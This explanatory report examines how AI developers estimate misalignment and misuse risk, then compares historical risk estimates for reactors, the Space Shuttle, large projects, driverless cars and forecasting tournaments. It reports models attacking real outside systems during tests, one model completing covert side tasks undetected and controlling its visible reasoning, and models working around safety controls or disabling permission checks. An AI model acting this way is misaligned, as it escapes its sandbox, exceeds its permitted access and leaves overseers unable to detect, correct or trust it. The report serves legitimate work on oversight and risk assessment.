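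Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% probability that a model is pervasively misaligned, then searches for signs of misalignment and finds none. The probability falls to about 0.5% if a misaligned model would show signs 90% of the time, but only to about 4% if it would show them 20% of the time. Mitigation also depends on how often signs appear, because staff can't respond to an attempt they don't detect. If 30% of the harm would escape mitigation in the first case and 90% in the second, the estimated risk is about 23 times higher in the second.

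The outside view offers no independent check on this, because the clean record of earlier models is reassuring only if those models couldn't have hidden a problem either. Anthropic stated this assumption openly in April. If it is false, the base rate and the direct analysis will both underestimate the risk, and a principal who is reassured by their agreement will be treating them as independent when they share an assumption.

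Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that neither capability evaluations nor auditing games give strong evidence that the tests would catch a model trying to hide. In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and see whether investigators can find it. Anthropic itself was only "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.

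Redwood Research also wants developers to justify their initial probability of covert capabilities more carefully, because a misaligned goal may survive training only in a model that has those capabilities. If so, a model that can't hide anything would seldom keep such a goal, which is reassuring about weak models. But any model that did keep one would tend to be good at hiding it, so a clean test result would be least informative about the most dangerous models.

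The assumption has since become harder to defend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and it kept the rating at "low".

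### The change from "very low" to "low"

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, the summary of its system card rated the alignment risk as "low", while a later section rated it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, the August report rated the risk from Mythos 5 and Model 2 as "low", and this rating was intentional.

Anthropic raised its overall rating for Mythos 5 between the two documents, although the model was the same. It had become less confident in its own arguments after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked real outside systems during tests, and it attributes the new rating to this "increased uncertainty". It did not identify a claim that had failed badly enough to require the change.

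It was reasonable for Anthropic to raise its estimate. The incidents weren't catastrophes and don't show that "very low" was wrong, but they did show that models could reach real systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated, and that Anthropic could take months to find out. An error of this kind is a reason to expect other undiscovered errors, which no single term in the formula accounts for. The size of the increase is harder to judge, because Anthropic may have doubled its estimate or multiplied it by a hundred.

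The fourth incident in Anthropic's tests is relevant to an earlier rating. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in January, before Anthropic published its February report on that model, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The continuity argument relied on everyday use, and this incident took place in a cybersecurity test, so it doesn't directly refute the argument. But it shows that a developer can sincerely report seeing no serious warning signs because it hasn't looked in the right place.

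When Anthropic judged in its August report that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, it also knew that it had not yet reviewed the Mythos 5 transcripts from AISI's incident.

### The corrected weapons rating

Anthropic's other main correction concerned the risk of people using its models to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) had rated this risk "very low but not negligible" and listed real-time classifiers, which detect and block dangerous exchanges, among its main safeguards.

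Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August, Anthropic retrospectively changed the February rating to "low".

This is evidence about human misuse. It doesn't show that Claude is more likely to do harm on its own initiative when given a task, so a principal shouldn't count it as a failure by a delegate. But any principal could make the same mistake in estimating risk. An inside view often includes a factor for how much harm a safeguard will stop, and that factor is wrong if some of the traffic never passes through the safeguard.

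If a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, letting 1% of all dangerous requests bypass it nearly doubles the number that get through. The effect would be smaller here if contractors were less likely than other users to want a weapon. For an invoice agent, the equivalent would be a second route into the payment system that skips the check on amounts. Testing the check more thoroughly wouldn't reveal that route. To find it, somebody would have to compare the payments leaving the bank with the payments that were checked.

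### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot, when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low (METR, 2025). In its review of the February report on Opus 4.6, METR said that weeks of public use without major incidents had raised its confidence.

This is outside-view evidence, and it is very weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. Even if that risk were an alarming 10% a year, four weeks would pass without a catastrophe about 99% of the time. The quiet weeks are better evidence about the lesser incidents that would come before a catastrophe, but only if people would notice those incidents, and Anthropic had not noticed the one in January.

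METR was more critical of the February section on automated research and development, which covers the risk of AI speeding up technical progress, including progress in AI itself. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support that rating. The rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, a small sample that wasn't independent of the developer. In May, METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report.

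Some reviewers of the August report could see more than others. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

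METR also had extensive non-public data for the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. METR's two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic intends the threshold to give warning before the danger arrives.

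Outside reviewers are getting more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, because it can't publish everything that bears on its risk estimates. Such reviewers can check facts that the public can't, but their agreement with a developer's estimate is still not a second measurement of the risk. Redwood Research notes that METR's first Frontier Risk Report also relies on claims that tests are reliable, so METR and Anthropic could both be wrong for the same reason.

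### Would Anthropic notice a problem?

thezvi had a blunt answer to Anthropic's argument that it would see signs of serious misalignment: it had failed to see models breaking into real systems during its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted a search. The comparison isn't exact. Those tests had different monitoring from everyday internal use, and the models weren't trying to hide from Anthropic. But the second difference makes the objection stronger, because a model that was trying to hide should be harder to catch.

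He also disputed the claim that Anthropic would probably mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Unknown misalignment has already escaped detection, which is a reason to doubt that the next defence would work. But some defences don't depend on detecting misalignment. Limiting access to a model's weights, or confining its actions to a sandbox, can stop a harmful action whatever the motive. Monitoring does depend on detection, and Anthropic's own wording on this point was only "somewhat likely".

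thezvi's objection to the eight pathways resembles the problem of missing branches in a fault tree. Once Anthropic has prepared for eight listed dangers, its defences against them are little evidence of how it would cope with a ninth. To test that, it would need to check its defences against dangers that nobody had in mind when designing them. Reading the arguments made thezvi less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected them to be stronger. He was inclined to rate the risk "medium".

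The same critic thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading the report, because the company had disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. Most of the evidence against Anthropic's ratings comes from Anthropic, including the errors it listed in April, the missing classifiers and the incident from January. Since a developer that published no ratings would have none to correct, a principal comparing developers shouldn't treat Anthropic's corrections as a sign that its models are more dangerous than those of a company that has disclosed less.

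### Why verbal ratings can't be scored

Anthropic's rating of "very low" can't be scored with a scoring rule because it isn't a numerical probability. If one reader takes "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another takes it to mean 1 in a million, they can both accept the rating and disagree by a factor of 10,000. No outcome would show which reader had understood it correctly. Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove the rating wrong, since events with very low probabilities sometimes happen.

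thezvi complained that the terms have no strict definitions, and the documents show the effect. Anthropic gave three of its four main risks a form of "very low" in February, then described the risks as "low" for all four on the next page. METR "agreed" that sabotage risk in the pilot was low, although Anthropic had said very low. In April, the risk rose and the label stayed the same apart from an added phrase, so "very low" covers a range of unknown width.

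Anthropic also changed the event it was rating. In February, the threat included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations. In April, Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes" and dropped the two pathways that ran through other AI developers and governments, because Mythos Preview wasn't on general release. So April's higher rating covered a narrower set of harms than February's. None of the headline ratings has a unit of exposure, so readers can't tell whether "very low" applies to one year, to a model's whole time in service or to everything that might eventually follow from its use.

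Anthropic put a number on severity by prioritizing versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by 50% or more relative to its existing level. If that level were 2%, it would rise to at least 3%. But Anthropic gave neither the existing level nor the probability that its models would cause such an increase, so the expected harm can't be calculated from the 50% figure.

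Numerical ratings would also be hard to score. Developers have published four main reports in less than a year, about closely related models, and that record is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. But numerical ratings would let readers see how large a revision was and check whether the parts added up to the total. A tenfold range with a stated time period, like those Wisakanto and colleagues use, would be enough for that.

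Some of OpenAI's published judgements describe what a model may be able to do, not how likely it is to do harm. For example, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's deployment simulations, by contrast, predict rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, so Williams and colleagues could discover that some of their forecasts were wrong.

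Anthropic has data it could use to make similar forecasts. It reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If Anthropic published a predicted rate for its next model before release, outsiders could score the prediction within weeks. As with OpenAI's graders, a good score would give no information about misbehaviour that the monitors miss.

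## How accurate were such estimates for earlier technologies?

Anthropic's verbal ratings can't be scored for accuracy, but engineers and planners have published numerical estimates for decades. Nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle and large transport projects have records long enough to check such estimates, and those made by the people in charge were usually too low. Driverless cars have a shorter record but are the closest precedent for giving a machine a job that people used to do.

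### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. It used event trees and fault trees to estimate how often the core of an American reactor would melt. The estimate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300.

By the early 2010s the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, which at the study's rate should have produced 0.75 core melts. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists three: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The observed rate was four times the estimate. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more core melts would have been about 4%.

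Other researchers count more accidents. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts each of the three Fukushima meltdowns separately, because each reactor contributed its own reactor-years to the total. It also includes partial meltdowns at two French reactors and one in East Germany. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) treats Fukushima as one accident but uses a longer list of partial meltdowns. Rose and Sweeting (2016) used lists of accidents compiled by the Guardian newspaper and an energy researcher.

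| Accidents counted | Counted by | Observed rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Benjamin and colleagues | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Core melts on the two published lists | Rose and Sweeting | 1 in 3,704 | 5 |
| Six, with Fukushima as one | Raju | 1 in 2,541 | 8 |
| Eight, with Fukushima as three | Raju | 1 in 1,906 | 10 |
| Ten, with Fukushima as one | Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 1 in 1,450 | 14 |

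Which accidents to count depends on what the estimate is for. A reactor's owner loses the reactor in almost any meltdown, so the longest list suits the owner's insurer. People who live nearby care more about releases of radioactive material. Counts of large releases also differ. Raju includes Three Mile Island, while Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, leave it out because little escaped.

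The study's upper bound fits the record better than its headline figure. If the true rate had equaled that bound, the chance of eight or more damaged reactors would have been about 9%, so only the longest list is clearly inconsistent with it.

Defenders of the method reply that some of these accidents happened in reactors that WASH-1400 did not cover. It analysed American light-water reactors, and neither Chernobyl nor the damaged French reactors were of that type. American power reactors had one core melt in nearly 4,000 reactor-years up to the early 2010s. The study's estimated rate gives an 18% chance of at least one in that time, so the fairest reference class has too few accidents to show whether the estimate was accurate.

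The record of outcomes can also be wrong. A 1981 paper defended the study, arguing from operating experience that its estimate could not be too low. *Comments on "WASH-1400"*, a letter replying to that paper, rejected the conclusion but accepted that no light-water reactor had yet suffered a core melt. Part of the core at Three Mile Island had melted in 1979, but engineers discovered this only when they were able to look inside.

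Defenders also reply that reactors have become safer. When Escobar Rangel and Lévêque let the accident rate change steadily over time, they estimated that it fell by about 11% a year. That put the 2011 rate at about 1 in 31,000, close to recent engineering estimates, although Fukushima alone had more than tripled the figure. Rose and Sweeting found little or no improvement, depending on which list they used.

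The years since Fukushima give the defenders some support. Visualizing Energy counts ten core-damage events up to the end of 2021, the same number as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque had counted a decade earlier, although total experience had grown from 14,500 to more than 19,000 reactor-years. If the rate were a constant 1 in 1,450 reactor-years, the chance of no new events over that period would have been less than 5%. The chance would have been about 30% at Rose and Sweeting's rate, so the lack of new events is much weaker evidence against their estimate.

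Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, but they detected no change in the share of incidents that became very costly. They also estimate that events costing more than $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent as the standard risk curves implied.

Much of the gap between WASH-1400's estimate and the accident record comes from accident paths that its analysts left out. According to Benjamin and colleagues, Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate instruments, which the study hadn't considered. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses didn't yet cover. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and counting it alone gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, close to the study's prediction. One accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that the analysts estimated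 the risk from the paths they included reasonably well.

Analysts can badly underestimate even known risks if they assume that failures are independent. Fukushima had 13 backup generators, and a single tsunami disabled 12 of them. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

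The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioned WASH-1400, but said in 1978 that it did not regard the study's overall risk figures as reliable. Sornette and colleagues note that specialists mainly use such assessments to discuss and improve safety measures. Yet manufacturers still quote the overall figures. Westinghouse puts the core-damage rate of its AP1000 reactor at about 1 in 2 million per reactor-year, some 60 times lower than the 2011 rate from the improving trend. Raju argues that the accident record rules out such figures with near certainty, even if safety has improved exponentially. But all the accidents happened to older designs, so his argument is stronger against the method than against the AP1000.

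### The Space Shuttle

After the loss of Challenger and its crew in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one.

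NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, the second being Columbia in 2003. Azizi's *PRA Application to Offshore Drilling Critical Systems* puts the loss rate at 1.48% per flight, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been 39% at the rate the engineers estimated and about 1 in a million at the managers' rate.

An outside view was also available from the official responsible for range safety, who had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so even the most favourable of these rates implies that the boosters alone would cause a loss about once in 50 flights. Boosters actually caused one loss in 135 flights. The base rate was a little pessimistic,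 while the managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 1,500.

NASA rejected the comparison because the earlier rockets carried no crew. Its officials wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Shortly before the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA used what it had learnt over 30 years to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the accidents. The risk rose once, by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit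 the Shuttle.

By these figures, even the engineers underestimated the risk of the early flights by a factor of about ten. The recalculated risk comes from a model, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the flight record. If the risk was 1 in 10 on each of the first 25 flights, there was a 27% chance of losing no more than one of them.

*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes the Shuttle programme's manager as saying of the risk that there had been "no way to know at the time". That is too generous, because although nobody could have known the exact figure, the rocket record pointed to a risk of several per cent, and the 24 successful flights before Challenger ruled out only failure rates above about 12%.

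Those flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. Officials took this near miss as evidence of a "safety factor of three", because a seal in tests failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong.

Later assessments were better but still too optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that before the 87th flight the true risk was about three times what a detailed assessment would have found. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, attribute much of the optimism to leaving out human causes. They describe a Titan rocket that failed in 1999 after somebody entered a wrong exponent in the flight software.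 Testers missed the error because they had used default values instead of those for the actual flight.

Enough new rockets have flown to give a useful base rate. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) found 15 failures in 151 launches, or about 1 in 10, among the first two flights of new or substantially changed American rockets from experienced developers. Engineering assessments had given much lower figures because they usually describe a mature rocket, whose worst design errors engineers have already found and fixed. Cross and Vesely start from the historical rate and reduce it only for proven parts. In their example of a fairly complex rocket, adjusting for proven boosters and upper-stage engines lowers the first-flight risk from 13.4% to 9.0%.

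### Large projects

Cost overruns are much more common than rocket failures, so planners can draw on many outcomes. In a 2002 study, Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared forecast and final costs for 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects cost about 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. If the errors had been random, overruns and savings would have roughly cancelled out.

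Reference class forecasting uses records of past cost overruns to correct a budget. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into a procedure for the British transport ministry in 2004. The planner chooses a class of similar completed projects and works out how often they exceeded their estimates and by how much. The client decides what risk of overspending to accept, and the planner raises the estimate by the percentage that would have left only that share of past projects over budget.

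Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2 was the first project to use the procedure, in October 2004. Its planners expected to spend £320 million, a base estimate of £256 million plus a 25% contingency. Among rail projects in the reference class, adding 40% to the base estimate would have covered the final cost of half, and adding 57% would have covered four in five. Without needing to know what might go wrong with the tram, the reviewers calculated that the city needed about £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and about £400 million for an 80% chance.

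The tram opened in May 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The comparison is rough because the route had changed since the original estimate, but the corrected budget was closer than the planners' own, though still far too low. The reviewers had partly expected this. They had warned that the percentages applied to estimates made when a client decides to build, and that Edinburgh's project was at an earlier, riskier stage.

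One overrun can't show that the method is badly calibrated, because one project in five should exceed a budget that has an 80% chance of being enough. A proper test would take many corrected budgets, count how many were enough, and compare their errors with those of the original budgets. Even that test could make the method look more accurate than it is, because managers given larger budgets may spend the extra money. Several governments have found reference class forecasting persuasive enough to adopt, but that doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate. There is strong evidence that planners should raise their estimates, but much weaker evidence that this procedure raises them by the right amount.

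### Driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how many test miles it would take to show that driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers. The American death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

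Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even with no deaths, that would fall just short of the target, and one death would raise the target to about 435 million miles. But crashes and injuries are common enough that their rates can be compared with those of human drivers after far fewer miles.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Its human benchmarks come from police-reported crashes and the miles people drove. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

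*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a later comparison by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, shows how much the result depends on the benchmark. People report only about half of their crashes to the police, whereas companies with driverless cars had to tell regulators about far smaller incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. The researchers therefore kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which were 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on.

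Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places and years, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. If the 22% share also held for Waymo's driverless cars alone, counting every reported crash would have given about 5.8 per million miles and made the cars look about 45% worse than human drivers.

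The result also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The benchmark is an average that includes drunk and sleepy drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver.

IIHS counted 50 comparable crashes involving cars made by Waymo's rival Cruise, but it could not calculate a rate for driverless cars in general because only Waymo provided its driverless mileage. If companies with good records are more willing to publish their mileage, Waymo's rate will be too low a base rate for the next company's cars. Human drivers' rate would also have been a poor forecast for Waymo, about three times too high.

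### Which method did better, and what AI agents have in common with these cases

The outside view worked best for new rockets and transport projects. Both had plenty of past cases, and the inside-view estimates left out most of the early mistakes in the system or plan. Optimism among people who wanted the project to go ahead probably made those estimates less accurate. At NASA, the working engineers' estimates were far more accurate than their managers', so the inside view alone doesn't explain the managers' error.

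Direct analysis did better where engineers knew the causes of failure and had corrected their models after earlier accidents. WASH-1400 was roughly right about known risks, and recent reactor assessments may be roughly right overall if the improvement in safety is real. Waymo's record became a better basis for estimating ordinary car crashes than human drivers' record or an analysis of the software. These comparisons probably make direct analysis look worse than it usually is, because people are more likely to re-examine an old estimate after a disaster than after decades without one.

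Like early rockets, AI agents are new, complex and under commercial pressure. Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin to direct estimates for risks that analysts have missed or underrated. They would add nothing for a system that has been used at least 125 times and whose risk has levelled off. For new technology developed under significant time pressure, where cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, they would add about four times the known risk. An estimate of 1 harmful payment in 100,000 would then become 1 in 20,000. Because the multipliers come mostly from spaceflight, they are weaker evidence for the size of the margin than for the claim that a direct estimate for a new agent is likely to be too low.

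An agent doesn't become a mature system just by processing 125 invoices, which it can do in a day. In the rocket programmes that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the chance of failure halved after about 40 flights because engineers fixed each cause as soon as it appeared. A firm can't fix the cause of a wrong payment it hasn't noticed, and a model update can introduce new faults, as the change to the Shuttle's foam did.

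Estimating how often an agent will misread invoices is closer to the Waymo case, because the harm is frequent enough to compare with the clerks' record, provided that both counts use the same definition of an error. Clerks may well leave small mistakes unreported, as drivers do, while software logs them all. For a rare and severe harm, such as an agent covertly sabotaging the payment system, the principal has almost no past cases to check the estimate against, much like the reactor analysts of 1975.

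## How well do forecasters, experts and AI models judge AI risks?

When the records contain too little data to estimate how likely a harm is, a principal can ask for the judgement of people with a good forecasting record, people who know AI, or AI models themselves. Researchers have scored the forecasts of all three against outcomes, but almost always on questions about something other than harm.

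### Base rates in forecasting tournaments

Between 2010 and 2020 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran tournaments in which thousands of people estimated the probabilities of hundreds of mostly political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which called its most accurate members superforecasters.

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues looked for base rates in forecasters' written explanations. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster took an inside view and wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017.

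The researchers trained a classifier to detect when forecasters used comparison classes and ran it on 69,263 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters who used comparison classes more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32, the highest of any feature they measured. Among 485 people hired online for a 2019 tournament, the correlation was 0.18. Forecasters who acknowledged opposing considerations also did better in both tournaments. The two habits resemble Kahneman and Tversky's advice to start from the average of a class and then adjust for the case.

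A correlation of 0.32 means that the use of comparison classes accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy, and even that may have other causes. Superforecasters mentioned base rates more often, but they also worked in teams, had training and wrote longer explanations. A Good Judgment Project experiment gives better evidence. It randomly assigned some forecasters to training that took no more than an hour and included lessons on comparison classes. In each of four years, their Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters. The training also covered other topics, such as averaging independent evidence, so the lessons on comparison classes may explain only part of the gain.

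This evidence covers short periods, and most of the events were not rare. Questions in the 2019 tournament stayed open for 97 days on average, and only 15 of the 399 concerned technology. Predictability tends to decline over longer periods, though at varying rates, according to *Long range subjective probability*, a study of geopolitical forecasts.

Karvetski and colleagues also excluded forecasts from the 2019 tournament if the crowd was already about 95% sure of the right answer. This rule made sense for their purpose, but it would exclude nearly every forecast of whether an invoice agent will lose money on its next 1,000 payments. We therefore can't infer from their study that people who use base rates can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000.

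### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, compared how superforecasters and experts judged much larger risks, including threats to humanity, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In four stages, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and debated them, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

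The AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

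Superforecasters have the better general record, but it comes mainly from geopolitics, where reference classes are fairly clear and anyone who reads the news has some idea of how things work. Neither was true of AI in 2022, so expertise may have mattered more. But people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

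By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, including four on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI progress that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
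| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four questions were independent, the outcomes would have been about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

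Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts' better result on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

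Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or improbable events that didn't happen. In OpenAI's study of deployment simulation, the previous model's rate was similarly hard to beat as a prediction.

Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. This is only a weak test, because few of the questions concerned AI and the most and least accurate groups differed little. Still, a principal can't use accuracy on the questions resolved so far to decide between the 12% and 2% estimates, and the next questions resolve in 2030.

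*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two other contests, organised by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt. Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in these, in 2021 and again in 2023, and in 2023 experts underestimated it even more. Which group does worse therefore varies, but the error in these contests has consistently been to underestimate progress.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on the institute's regular panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. This happened in September 2026, 14 years before the deadline, although one event can't show that 60% was too low.

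In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80% instead of METR's usual 50%. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured one model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

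### Forecasts closer to harm

A harm forecast depends on what AI can do and on how much difference that makes in the world. The institute's studies of biological risk suggest that people can overestimate one and underestimate the other.

In the first study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate for actual conditions was therefore 1.5%, five times the headline figure of 0.3%.

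The second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the predictions of 77 forecasters with the measured results of an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models.

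| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters overestimated AI in this case. About five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, so the trial couldn't rule out a small benefit from the models, but its results are hard to reconcile with a success rate of 27%. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, although the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger.

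After participants learned the trial's result, their median forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Those who had predicted the result best had started at 0.18%, not far from everyone else. As in the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate on a question that researchers could score had similar views on the harm to people who were less accurate.

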